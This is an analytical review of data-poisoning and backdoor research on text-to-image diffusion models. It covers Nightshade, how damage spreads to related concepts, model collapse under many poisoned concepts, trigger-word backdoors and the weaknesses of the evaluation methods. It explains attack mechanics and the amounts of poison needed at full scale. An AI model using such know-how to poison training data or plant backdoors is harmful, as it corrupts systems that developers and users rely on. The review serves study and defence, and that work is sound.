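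If "dog" counted as a correct label for "husky", a picture of a poodle would pass as well as a picture of a husky, and the test would understate the damage. If "husky" and "dog" were both on the list of labels CLIP could choose from, CLIP might label a good picture of a husky "dog", and the test would record a failure that the poison didn't cause.

Mistakes of the second kind can be very common. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) generated images with a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and labeled them with a standard image classifier. For the prompt "cassette player", the classifier's top prediction was correct for only 5.4 percent of images, but the correct label was among its top five for 96.6 percent. The Clumber spaniel, another breed, was among the top ten predictions for 315 of 500 images of English springers. The team therefore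 counted a classification as correct if the right label was among the top five.

Classifier errors matter for the distance table because a classifier confuses similar concepts most often, and the spread also appears greatest among similar concepts. But this confusion would raise the failure rate by roughly the same amount at every dose, so it can't explain why the rate for concepts at distances between 3.0 and 6.0 rose from 69 to 88 percent as the team added poison. The sample images also show damage to "puppy" and "husky" after 200 poison samples targeting "dog". Spread to near-synonyms is therefore real, but the 76 percent for the nearest neighbors could be too high. Running the same test on the clean model at each distance would show by how much.

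### Painters and their styles

After 200 poison samples targeting "fantasy art", Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing both for a dragon and for a painting by Michael Whelan, while its imitation of Van Gogh hardly changed. Going by the distance table, little damage should have spread to "dragon", because it lies far from "fantasy art" in the text encoder.

The team then ran a larger test with 195 artists and the 28 art styles they are known for. They poisoned each style and prompted the model with only the artist's name, as in "a painting by Picasso" after an attack on "cubism". Across the four models, these prompts failed 77 to 81 percent of the time with 100 poison samples, 91 to 96 percent with 200, and 96 to 99 percent with 300. Prompts that named the poisoned styles failed at about the same rates.

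The result for the from-scratch model is weak evidence, because that model learned from captions without proper nouns and may have been unable to paint like Picasso before the attack. The other three models were trained on captions with many artists' names, so their results are stronger evidence. Even so, the paper doesn't report how often a clean model fails on artists' names. That rate may not be zero, since many painters worked in several styles and CLIP might not always recognize a clean model's "painting by Picasso" as cubist.

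The poison may also have affected some painters' names directly. Nightshade takes its captions from real image-caption pairs, and a caption about cubism may well mention Picasso. If so, some poisoned pairs taught the model false associations with his name as well as with the style.

Related concepts were damaged more in a variant of the attack that also allowed captions close in meaning to the poisoned concept but without its word. With 100 poisons, the failure rate rose from 69 to 78 percent for concepts at distances of 3.0 to 6.0 from the poisoned one, and from 22 to 32 percent at 6.0 to 9.0. The poisoned concept itself failed about as often as in the original attack. Repeating the test on painters, using no captions that name a painter, could separate indirect spread from direct poisoning.

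### Two poisoned concepts in one prompt

Shan and colleagues also poisoned two concepts in the same model, using 100 poison samples for each. One attack made the model generate cats for "dog", and the other made it generate impressionism for "fantasy art". Both attacks took effect when a prompt mentioned both concepts, producing a cat in an impressionist-like style.

This fits how cross-attention works, since each word in a prompt supplies its own key and value. But the evidence consists only of sample images, and the pair was an easy case because a picture can show both an object and a style. Two attackers who poisoned "dog" and "puppy" with different destination concepts would probably interfere with each other, but the team didn't test that.

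### Why an error carries over to nearby words

The text encoder normally stays fixed, so the encodings of "dog" and "puppy" are as similar after the attack as before. The denoising network also uses the same weights for every word.

A single layer shows the effect. Suppose the network computes a word's value as $v = We$, where $e$ is the word's encoding and $W$ is a matrix of weights. A training step on a poisoned pair changes the matrix by

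$$\Delta W = u\,e_{\text{dog}}^{T}$$

where the vector $u$ depends on the prediction error. The value for "puppy" then changes too, by

$$\Delta W\, e_{\text{puppy}} = u\,(e_{\text{dog}} \cdot e_{\text{puppy}})$$

although "puppy" never appeared in the caption. If both encodings have length $r$ and lie a distance $D$ apart, the change for "puppy" as a fraction of the change for "dog" is

$$s = 1 - \frac{D^2}{2r^2}$$

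For close neighbors, $s$ is nearly 1, and it falls faster as the distance grows. The failure rates in the table roughly follow this pattern. The formula explains the trend but doesn't predict the exact percentages, because a real network has many layers and processes whole captions.

Clean images carry over in the same way. A correctly captioned picture of a puppy moves the weights toward puppies, and a fraction $s$ of that movement also applies to "dog". The clean data that protect a concept are therefore roughly

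$$c_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j s_j\,c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the number of clean images for each word $j$. Semantic frequency is a simple version of this sum, with $s_j$ set to 1 for words within 4.8 and to 0 for all others. The distance table suggests that this cutoff is about right, if both distances use the same scale, because spread is strong up to 6.0 and much weaker beyond.

Research on concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen thing, gives some independent support. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, removed "garbage truck" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that pictures of boats, cars and buses matched their prompts less well, while pictures of women hardly changed. They then repeated the erasure while training the model to keep its old response to one other prompt.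 Keeping the response to "road" protected the remaining concepts better than keeping the response to an empty prompt, which suggests that training on one related concept can protect others not included in the training. Protection was best when they repeatedly picked the concept that the erasure was damaging most and kept the model's response to that.

### Rewording the prompt

Shan and colleagues use an example to show why spread matters. If poison affected only the exact word "dog", an image service could automatically replace it with "big puppy". But "puppy" is so close to "dog" that it would probably fail almost as often, and a word distant enough to escape the damage will often mean something else. The service would also have to know which word was poisoned.

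Rewording a prompt can often recover an erased concept. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on objects in 11 broad categories. After they erased a category such as "vehicle", prompts for its members, such as "car" or "red car", still produced vehicles. In eight of the 11 categories, such prompts produced the erased category roughly 80 percent of the time or more. Adding an adjective to the erased term could also recover it, since models that could no longer draw "a bird" still drew one when prompted with "a red bird".

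Nightshade was much harder to avoid by rewording the prompt than erasure was, since it also spoiled prompts such as "a blue dog". Perhaps its effect was more general because the poison used varied, real captions, while many erasure methods use narrow prompts. But Saha and colleagues also found that erasure held for prompts similar to the erased one and weakened as prompts became less similar, much as poisoning does. A user might therefore still get a dog from a poisoned model by describing it in sufficiently unusual words, though most users wouldn't know to try this.

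### Spread in other experiments

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) also found that damage spread, using a much cruder attack. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, they trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 copies and variants of a hateful meme, all captioned "a photo of a cat". The model then produced images resembling the meme for "dog", and also for "truck" and "airplane".

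The team measured how similar two concepts are to the model itself. They generated 100 pictures of each with the clean model, encoded the pictures and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{1}{|I_a|\,|I_b|}\sum_{i \in I_a}\sum_{j \in I_b}\cos\big(E(i),E(j)\big)$$

Here $I_a$ and $I_b$ are the two sets of pictures and $E$ is an image encoder. The less similar a concept was to the poisoned one, the less its pictures resembled the meme. This held for all four memes tested, with either "cat" or "dog" as the poisoned concept.

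The ranking supports the idea that damage spreads by similarity, but it covers only four concepts. The damage to "truck" and "airplane" seems to conflict with the distance table, where distant concepts were unharmed. The training data probably explain the difference. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained the model on the poisoned pairs alone, 40 times over, so no clean pictures of trucks counteracted the change. Shan's team mixed their poisoned pairs with tens of thousands of clean ones.

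In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (July 2026), Mansi, Kori and Leofante found similar behavior when they deliberately moved a few concepts. They built a graph that links two concepts more strongly the more they depend on the same cross-attention weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they trained the model to bring two sexual terms closer to "nudity", four related terms that they hadn't trained, including "shirtless" and "attractive female", also moved closer, by 0.15 to 0.22 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

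The shift inside the model didn't always change the pictures. The share of pictures that a vision-language model flagged as nudity rose from 40 to 60 percent for "shirtless" but stayed at 26 percent for "attractive female". Mansi and colleagues don't report whether unrelated words such as "teapot" shifted, so the result doesn't show how far the effect spread. Their method also changed the text encoder, which ordinary training doesn't do.

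Erasure experiments provide the broadest evidence for both forms of spread. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased one concept from a model and measured how often it still drew related concepts correctly. The table shows their results for three of the five erasure methods.

| Relation | Erased concept and a relative | Before erasure | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
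|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | cat, tiger | 85% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Similar painting style | Van Gogh, Cézanne | 69% | 23% | 49% | 27% |
| Same category | goldfish, koi | 92% | 37% | 67% | 60% |
| Common pair | sun, moon | 89% | 58% | 71% | 65% |

Accuracy for painters fell by 20 to 46 points, consistent with the strong spread among painters in the Nightshade tests. Accuracy fell about as much for words that often occur together, such as "sun" and "moon", as for animals that look alike. A fourth method, UCE, lowered accuracy by only about two points for look-alikes and common pairs, but it left the erased object in 42 percent of the pictures in the look-alike test. How much damage spreads therefore depends on how, and how strongly, training changes the weights.

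### Text distance or visual similarity

Shan and colleagues used text to predict how the damage spreads, and Wu, Yu and colleagues used images. Neither team compared the two measures. The measures also overlap, because CLIP is trained on both images and text, so its text encoder places many words according to how the things they name look.

Text distance works well for near-synonyms and needs no generated pictures. It misses cases such as "fantasy art" and Michael Whelan, where visual similarity should do better. One reason may be that concepts with very different names can share parts of the network. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identifies the units in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that respond to each of 40 concepts. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, up to 71 percent of the units that responded to either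 concept responded to both.

Developers could combine text similarity and image similarity. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) first finds candidates by text similarity and then ranks them by how similar their generated pictures are. A developer who suspected an attack on "dog" could use such a list to decide which other words to check. But the first step would still miss a painter whose name has low text similarity to the name of the style.

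Both measures are also symmetric, a limitation that a better encoder would not remove. The distance from "dog" to "husky" equals the distance from "husky" to "dog", but the damage may be greater in one direction. Bui, Vu and colleagues erased concepts one at a time from a set of 25 and measured the effect on the rest. Erasing one concept could harm a second much more than erasing the second harmed the first. Two concepts that the model already drew poorly, "oboe" and "bell cote", got worse whichever concept the team erased. If poisoning works the same way, an attack on "dog" would harm a rare breed more than an attack on the breed would harm "dog", because the breed has fewer clean pictures of its own.

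The damage to related concepts may also depend on the replacement concept. Bui, Vu and colleagues found that erasing a concept damaged others least when they replaced it with a close relative, such as one spaniel with another, and more when they replaced it with something unrelated. Many of Nightshade's randomly chosen destination concepts were unrelated to the poisoned concept. An attack that turned "dog" into "wolf" might therefore spread less than one that turned it into "handbag", even though the distances from "dog" to its neighbors would be the same.

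## Loss of general image quality when many concepts are poisoned

An attack on one concept damages about 70 related ones but leaves most of the model's other concepts intact. When Shan and colleagues attacked hundreds of concepts in the same model, its images got worse for all kinds of prompts, including prompts for concepts they had not attacked. Researchers call this general degradation "model implosion". It might happen because hundreds of false associations conflict with one another, or because a large part of the training data is bad.

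### Results for two models

The team picked random nouns from the training data and made 100 Nightshade poisons for each. The table gives the resulting alignment score and FID, along with the poison share, calculated from the number of poisons and the size of each training set. The share for Stable Diffusion XL is a range because its update used either 100,000 or 50,000 clean pairs.

| Model | Poisoned concepts | Poison share | Alignment score | FID |
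|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100 | 9–17% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 250 | 20–33% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 500 | 33–50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| From-scratch model | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| From-scratch model | 100 | 1.0% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| From-scratch model | 250 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| From-scratch model | 500 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
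| From-scratch model | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.22 | 44.2 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse than AttnGAN, a 2017 image generator with an alignment score of 0.26 and an FID of 35.5. With 500, its scores were close to those of random noise. Sample images for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell" were noticeably worse at 250 concepts and looked like noise at 500 to 1,000.

These results for Stable Diffusion XL are weak evidence of a special vulnerability. At 250 concepts, between a fifth and a third of the update data was poison, and almost any training might go wrong with that much bad data. The results for the model trained from scratch are stronger evidence, since its FID rose by 5.3 points when about 1 percent of the data was poison and more than doubled at about 5 percent. Training the clean version of that model on all 3.3 million available pairs instead of one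 million improved its FID by only 0.7 points.

Even so, some of the 20,000 test prompts probably contained a poisoned noun or a closely related one. Images for those prompts would have failed even without general damage to the model, so these scores don't measure general damage alone.

The share of poisoned data doesn't seem to determine the damage by itself. If the update had 100,000 clean pairs, Stable Diffusion XL with 100 poisoned concepts had the same share of poisoned data as the model trained from scratch with 1,000. But FID rose by 13.5 points in Stable Diffusion XL and by 27 in the model trained from scratch. Perhaps poison does more harm when it is spread over more concepts, or perhaps a trained model is harder to damage than one that is still learning everything.

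### Whether the damage is accumulated spread

General degradation could simply be the combined effect of hundreds of separate attacks, each spreading to nearby concepts. In the tests of single attacks, about 18 of 2,000 concepts lay within a distance of 6.0 of the poisoned one, and 100 poison samples spoiled around 70 percent of the images of those nearby concepts. If poisoned concepts were scattered evenly, a randomly chosen concept would have a 60 percent chance of lying that close to at least one of 100 poisoned concepts, and a 90 percent chance with 250. Words form clusters, so the real chances are probably lower, but the damage could still reach much of the vocabulary.

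The result for "seashell" counts against this explanation, because its images turned to noise even though the word is far from most others. Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Nightshade, saw the same with "seashell" and "balloon" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both words were at a distance of more than 4.8 from every poisoned concept, so neither was a near-synonym of one, although poisoning can have weaker effects on concepts up to 9.0 away.

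### Learning captions as matching two graphs

Shan and colleagues suggested that misaligned text-image pairs make it harder for a model to learn how text and images correspond, but left investigating the cause to later work. Ding and colleagues developed this suggestion into a theory.

Learning to generate images from text can be modeled as matching points between two graphs. In one graph, each point is a caption, and the connections show how similar the captions are. In the other, each point is an image, and the connections show how similar the images look. The model learns to find the right image point for each caption point, using the training pairs as examples of correct matches.

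Their measure of how hard this is for a training set $T$ of $N$ pairs is called Alignment Difficulty:

$$AD(T) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\,D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_j) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_j)\,\big|$$

Here $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its caption. Each $D$ is a cosine distance between CLIP encodings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The first sum, the feature term, is the average distance between an image and its own caption. The second, the structure term, compares pairs of training examples and grows when the distance between two images differs greatly from the distance between their captions. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.8, a value the team took from earlier work on graph matching.

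An image of a chandelier captioned "bird" raises the feature term because the image is far from its caption. It also raises the structure term because the image resembles other images of chandeliers, while its caption resembles captions about birds.

### What the theorem proves

Ding and colleagues prove that Alignment Difficulty can rise with the number of poisoned concepts. Their proof uses a simplified training set in which $K$ concepts have $n = N/K$ pairs each and every distance is either 0 or 1. The attacker replaces $m$ of the $n$ pairs in each of $P$ concepts, using a different destination concept each time. The difficulty of the clean set is zero, and that of the poisoned set is at least

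$$\frac{\alpha m P}{N} + \frac{4(1-\alpha)\,m(n-m)P}{N^2}$$

This grows with $P$ as long as some clean pairs remain. The theorem shows only that some arrangement of the poisons has this property, and the proof gives an example.

The proof also fixes the number of poisons per concept, so targeting more concepts adds more poison. If the attacker instead spread a fixed number of poisons over more concepts, the first part of the formula, $\alpha$ times the poison share $mP/N$, would stay the same. The second part is at most $4(1-\alpha)/K$ times the poison share. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and 1,000 concepts, that is at most a thousandth of the first part. In the theorem's setting, difficulty therefore depends almost entirely on the amount of poison rather than the number of concepts it targets.

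Ding and colleagues conjecture that a model collapses once the difficulty exceeds what it can learn, and that it then responds to a word with a weighted average of all the images tied to that word, which may not look like anything recognizable. They can't say at what difficulty this happens, because it depends on the model and the data. They also warn against comparing difficulty values between datasets.

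A model that fitted the poisoned data perfectly would draw either a bird or a chandelier, so the conjecture needs a reason why the model fails to fit the data. Possible reasons are limited capacity and an update too short for the model to learn the contradictory examples.

### Forty poisons per concept

To test the theory, the team updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50,000 text-image pairs. They chose the poisoned concepts from the 500 most frequent nouns in LAION-Aesthetics. They used only 40 poisoned samples per concept, but this added up to 4,000 for 100 concepts and 20,000 for 500.

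They then generated five images for each of 1,000 common nouns. An image counted as accurate if its CLIP score with the prompt was above 0.236, a threshold chosen so that 90 percent of the clean model's images would pass. The table gives the share of accurate images.

| Poisoned concepts | Poison share | Mismatched captions, poisoned concepts | Mismatched captions, other concepts | Feature-space poison, poisoned concepts | Feature-space poison, other concepts |
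|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 64% | 66% | 81% | 72% |
| 250 | 20% | 43% | 44% | 60% | 63% |
| 500 | 40% | 37% | 34% | 58% | 55% |

Over all 1,000 nouns, accuracy at 500 poisoned concepts was 36 percent with mismatched captions and 57 percent with feature-space poisons.

The poisoned concepts did about as well as the others, and with 100 feature-space attacks they did better. Accumulated spread does not easily explain this, since spread should be weaker than the damage at its source. When Ding and colleagues poisoned a single concept in a separate test, at a poison share of 1 percent, only 12 percent of images of that concept were accurate, compared with 83 percent for other concepts. When many concepts were poisoned with 40 poisons each, most of the individual attacks seem to have failed, yet the model as a whole deteriorated. That looks more like the effect of a large amount of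 bad data than of hundreds of successful attacks.

The failure of the individual attacks is also a little surprising, because 50 feature-space poisons per concept worked 70 to 80 percent of the time in the Nightshade tests. The two teams judged images differently, and images that a classifier would reject may still pass a CLIP score threshold.

The choice of poisoned concepts made little difference to general image quality. The team compared an attack on the 500 most frequent nouns with one on the nouns ranked 1,501 to 2,000, and tested both poisoned models on 500 nouns that neither attack had targeted. The share of images that were both accurate and attractive was 38 percent after the first attack and 39 percent after the second.

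Prompts with two objects, such as a book under a clock, also failed. In a collapsed model, the attention maps for the two words were both scattered noise and looked much alike, so the model apparently no longer distinguished the two words.

### How well the difficulty score predicts the damage

Ding and colleagues report that Alignment Difficulty correlates strongly with damage to the model. With mismatched captions, the score rose from 0.441 for clean data to 0.470, 0.515 and 0.592 as the number of poisoned concepts grew.

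Almost any measure of the amount of poison would correlate in the same way. The feature term rose by about 0.47 times the poison share at all three doses, which is expected of an average when bad pairs of a fixed kind replace good ones. It would rise just as much if the false captions were random.

The structure term, which could in principle reflect how the false associations are arranged, fell from 0.149 to 0.144 with mismatched captions and to 0.137 with feature-space poisons. The team thinks it fell because randomly chosen destination concepts pull in different directions and partly cancel out, and because poisoned pairs have more regular links between text and image than web data do. The rise in the total score therefore came entirely from the feature term.

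The score also fails to rank the two kinds of poison correctly. Feature-space attacks on 500 concepts had a lower difficulty score than mismatched attacks on 100 (0.465 against 0.470) but left fewer images accurate (57 percent against 65 percent). This is probably because the score uses CLIP, and the altered photographs affect CLIP much less than they affect the generator's own encoder. A score based on the generator's encoder might do better.

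### Other base models

Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL were trained on the same data as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the difficulty was the same, but they failed differently. With 100 poisoned concepts and mismatched captions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 still passed the accuracy threshold 85 percent of the time. But only 29 percent of its images passed a separate threshold for visual appeal, down from 95 percent before the attack, and many were a single block of color. Some of those blocks must have counted as accurate, so the accuracy figures alone can be misleading. Ding and colleagues suspect that the decoder, which turns latents into pixels, handles unusual latents poorly in these two models.

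The team also trained models from scratch on 150,000 pairs. Accuracy fell from 76 percent to 64 percent with 100 poisoned concepts, 54 percent with 250 and 52 percent with 500. The paper mentions 40 poisons per concept for this test, but its general formula gives 120, and the difficulty scores match those of the earlier test almost exactly. The poison share was therefore probably 8 to 40 percent again, in which case the result for lower shares still depends on the one from-scratch model that Shan and colleagues trained.

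### False labels with a small vocabulary

Two further experiments suggest that the amount of bad data doesn't fully explain the loss of quality. In the first, Ding and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and added 3,000 mislabeled pictures to each class they attacked. With eight classes poisoned, 32 percent of all labels were false, but the model still drew the two remaining classes correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a clean model. The team concluded that the model hadn't collapsed, probably because ten labels are easy to learn even when many are wrong.

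The results were erratic, though. With only two classes poisoned and 11 percent of labels false, the model drew the other eight classes correctly 62 percent of the time. The team attributes such variation to known differences in difficulty between the classes. An average over two of only ten classes is weak evidence.

In the second experiment, the team updated a clean generator with 5,000 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each of 100 classes, after mislabeling every picture in the poisoned classes. They then tested the generator on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

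| Poisoned classes | Poison share | Correct images, other classes | Correct images, poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 74% | – |
| 10 | 10% | 72% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 57% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% | 0% |

In the ImageNet attack, the untargeted classes lost about one percentage point at a poison share of 10 percent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, unpoisoned concepts lost 24 points at a share of 8 percent with mismatched captions. The ImageNet attack targeted ten classes and the Stable Diffusion attack 100 concepts, so the number of false associations may matter after all. But the ImageNet update was also a tenth of the size, so it had less opportunity to change the model, and its images were judged with a classifier instead of CLIP scores.

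### The missing control

An experimenter could help separate the two explanations by randomly exchanging captions among the 20,000 mismatched pairs from the largest test. The images, the words and the number of false captions would stay the same, but "bird" would no longer be consistently paired with chandeliers. If the model deteriorated just as much, the amount of false text would be enough to explain general degradation. If it deteriorated much less, the consistent false associations would be causing most of the harm.

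The published tests always increase the number of concepts and the total number of poison samples together. A second comparison would keep that total fixed and vary only the number of concepts, for instance 400 poison samples for each of 50 concepts against 40 for each of 500.

Feature-space poisons need a separate control because the altered photographs may do harm regardless of their captions. A model trained on thousands of them might learn to produce latents that decode badly. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are consistent with this. At 500 concepts, feature-space poisons left more images accurate than mismatched captions did, but a smaller share passed the threshold for visual appeal (72 percent against 77 percent). An experimenter could test the idea by altering each photograph of a dog to resemble a different photograph of a dog and keeping the accurate caption.

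Neither Shan and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues report any of these controls. The nearest substitute comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that models improved when up to about 7.5 percent of their training pairs were randomly corrupted. Accuracy fell at a poison share of 8 percent, so the contrast suggests that consistency matters. But Chen's team trained its models from scratch and scored them differently, so the comparison can't replace a control.

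### Five hundred backdoors without collapse

Another way to study the cause is to look for cases where many false associations do no general harm. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to plant many backdoors in one model without ruining it. Each backdoor combines a rare trigger word with an ordinary one. For example, the model draws sunglasses for "sunglass" as usual, but a sandwich if the trigger appears next to the word.

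In the main test, eight simulated attackers took turns training Stable Diffusion 1.5 and planted a total of 500 backdoors. The triggers worked 95 percent of the time, as judged by CLIP. General image quality fell only slightly. For ordinary prompts, 93 percent of images were correct, compared with 96 percent for the clean model, and FID rose from 18.7 to 20.1.

Wang and colleagues attribute collapse to conflicting supervision, in which training data tie the same words and attention patterns to incompatible images. A trigger avoids much of this conflict because hardly any clean data contradict it, whereas Nightshade attacks ordinary words.

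However, these attackers control the training, unlike someone who posts images online. They also retrain the text encoder and mix in clean examples chosen to keep ordinary prompts working, so the main result doesn't isolate the effect of conflict. An additional test with 50 backdoors comes closer to isolating it. Replacing the chosen triggers with random rare words, while keeping the rest of the method the same, reduced the share of correct images for ordinary prompts from 94 to 25 percent as measured by CLIP and from 98 to 45 percent as judged by people. The amount of poisoned data presumably didn't change, so it can't explain the drop.

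For comparison, the team also tested earlier attacks, including EvilEdit, which changes a model's cross-attention weights directly and uses no training data. After 500 such changes, FID reached 80.9 and only 19 percent of images for ordinary prompts were correct. If that result is right, interference between many separate changes to the same weights can be enough to make a model collapse, even without poisoned data.

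By contrast, when Nightshade was used to poison 500 concepts, only 57 percent of images for ordinary prompts were correct, but FID was 21.6, hardly worse than for the clean model. Shan and colleagues had measured an FID of 47.4 for the same number of concepts in Stable Diffusion XL. The gap may be due to a difference in the number of poison samples per concept, which Wang and colleagues don't state.

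The low FID suggests that "implosion" covers two kinds of failure. In the first, the model no longer links words to the right concepts but still produces clear pictures. FID barely detects this because it is calculated without the prompts. In the second, the pictures themselves break down. Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly showed the first kind in tests by Ding and colleagues, where 77 percent of images still passed the threshold for visual appeal after mismatched attacks on 500 concepts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the second. False captions easily explain the first kind, but the second requires another cause, such as an unstable decoder or the altered photographs.

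Some scores in the Hydra study are repeated where they should probably differ. EvilEdit has identical scores on all three datasets. In the test of the method's components, the version with random triggers and ordinary training has the same four scores as Nightshade on another dataset. Large differences, such as the one between chosen and random triggers, are more believable than small ones, but they also need replication.

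### The amount of poison at full scale

Degrading a large model's general image quality would take far more poison than corrupting its output for one word. The from-scratch model reached an FID of 36.1 with one poisoned pair for every 20 clean pairs. At that ratio, a training set of 600 million pairs would need 30 million poisoned pairs, or 120 for each of the 250,000 early downloads of Nightshade. Even the milder damage seen with 1 percent poison would take about six million.

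These estimates assume that the share of poisoned data determines the damage, as Halder and colleagues found for corrupted text in language models. If general degradation instead requires successful attacks on many individual concepts, the total number of poisoned images needed is hardly smaller. By the 2 percent rule, poisoning 500 concepts as common as "dog" would take 12,000 images each, or six million in all.

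Fewer poisoned samples are needed to damage a model when the update is small, and 25,000 were enough to ruin Stable Diffusion XL. But they made up at least a fifth of the new data, and an outside attacker could reach that share only if the developer drew heavily on sources the attacker controlled. The developer would also notice the damage in almost any test image and could restore the previous version.

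## How far the experiments can be trusted

Most published figures on prompt-specific poisoning come from one research group at the University of Chicago. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and Haitao Zheng co-wrote the Nightshade paper, the degradation theory by Ding and colleagues, and the miscaptioning study by Wu and colleagues. The table compares the group's main tests with two from outside the group. Poison share covers all poisoned pairs in a training set, including those aimed at other concepts.

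| Study and attack | Model | Training | Clean pairs | Poisons per concept | Poison share | Attacker's knowledge | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, mismatched pairs | Small latent diffusion model | From scratch | 1 million | 500–1,000 | 0.05–0.1% | None needed | Wrong CLIP label |
| Shan and colleagues, Nightshade | Small latent diffusion model | From scratch | 1 million | 50–200 | 0.005–0.02% | Copy of the model | Wrong CLIP label |
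| Shan and colleagues, Nightshade | Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, DeepFloyd | Continued | 50,000 or 100,000 | 50–200 | 0.05–0.4% | Copy of the model | Wrong CLIP label |
| Ding and colleagues, 100–500 concepts | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL | Continued | 30,000–46,000 | 40 | 8–40% | Encoder, for feature-space poisons | Low CLIP score |
| Ding and colleagues, 100–500 concepts | Small latent diffusion model | From scratch | 90,000–138,000 | Probably 120 | Probably 8–40% | None needed | Low CLIP score |
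| Wu and colleagues, miscaptioning | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, FLUX | Continued | 9,375 | 125 | 25% | Copy of the captioner | Wrong CLIP label |
| Wu and colleagues, miscaptioning | Stable Diffusion 1.5 design | From scratch | About 487,500 | 500 | 2.5% | Copy of the captioner | Wrong CLIP label |
| Duan and colleagues, Nightshade baseline | Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 | Continued | Unclear | 768 in one run | 2% | Unclear | Added feature detected |
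| Wu, Yu and colleagues, memes | Stable Diffusion 2 | Continued | None | 20 | 100% | None needed | Likeness to the meme |

Poison makes up anywhere from 0.005 to 100 percent of the training data in these studies, so they support one another less than their similar success rates suggest. Of the tests in the table, only those by Shan and colleagues show poison corrupting the images a model generates for a word while making up less than 1 percent of the data. Those tests covered 121 concepts, so the result isn't peculiar to one word. But the evidence that a few crafted images can outweigh many more clean ones in the same training run comes from one small model at one dataset size.

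### What counts as success

Shan and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, count any wrong CLIP label as a success, so in an attack meant to turn dogs into cats, a dog too blurred to recognize counts the same as a perfect cat. If a model ignored its prompts and produced random noise, and CLIP had to choose among 91 object names, the attack's success rate would be about 99 percent, because the label would be right only once in 91 times on average.

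This measure counts failures, which suits an artist who wants the model to become useless for a word. It may understate that kind of damage, since human raters rejected more images than CLIP did. It doesn't suit a company that wants "luxury car" to produce its own brand, because only images of the destination concept, the brand, would help. For such an attacker, the published rates are upper limits. Shan and colleagues nevertheless describe Nightshade as able to control a prompt's output completely, which a count of failures can't establish.

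A stricter test would separately count images that show the requested concept, the destination concept or neither. If a poisoned model is asked for 100 pictures of dogs, a success rate of 80 percent could mean 75 cats and five unrecognizable animals, or ten cats and 70 ruined pictures. The poison would have given "dog" a new meaning in the first case, but only damaged the old meaning in the second. The sample images from Nightshade do show cats, but nobody has published the proportions.

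The test should also include words that nobody attacked, to separate a targeted effect from a general breakdown. Shan and colleagues did this for single attacks and found distant concepts almost unharmed. A general breakdown therefore can't explain their main results, but it could explain part of the miscaptioning results, where poison made up a quarter of the update data.

Small differences between success rates also deserve caution. Wu and colleagues generated ten images for each of 25 concepts and report margins of one or two percentage points. Those margins match what one would expect from sampling 250 independent images:

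$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{250}} \approx 0.017$$

The reported rates appear to leave out variation between training runs. A second run with different random numbers could easily give a rate several percentage points higher or lower. Ten images of the same concept also aren't independent, since a model that no longer links the word "cow" to the animal will probably fail on all ten.

Ding's team used a CLIP score cutoff instead of labels, counting an image as accurate if it scored above 0.236. The clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 model averaged 0.273, with a standard deviation of 0.028. If the spread stayed the same, a fall of 0.037 in the average would lower accuracy from 90 to 50 percent, so the accuracy figures are very sensitive to moderate changes in score. The researchers inspected images by hand and found the cutoff fair, but another team might have chosen a different one.

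The group also changed how it measures general image quality. Shan and colleagues used FID to show that many attacks together ruin a model. Ding and colleagues rejected FID, citing other research that found it a poor guide to how good generated images look, and used a score for visual appeal instead. Both measures got worse in poisoned models, so the damage is real, but its size is hard to compare across the two studies.

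### Whether CLIP is a fair judge

Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a text encoder from the CLIP family, and the experiments also use CLIP to score whether the image fits the prompt. The generator and the score could therefore share the same errors. If CLIP represents two breeds of dog almost identically, the generator may mix them up and the score may not show it, which would hide damage from the poisoning.

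The opposite error, counting good pictures as failures, mainly affects the measurements of spread. For these, Shan and colleagues sorted the concepts using text encodings and scored the images with CLIP.

CLIP's use in both the Stable Diffusion models and the evaluation probably matters little for the main results. The evaluation uses CLIP's image encoder, which the Stable Diffusion models don't use for training. DeepFloyd encodes prompts with T5, a language model trained without images, and Nightshade succeeded against it 90 percent of the time, about as often as against the other models. People who looked at the images also judged the attack successful.

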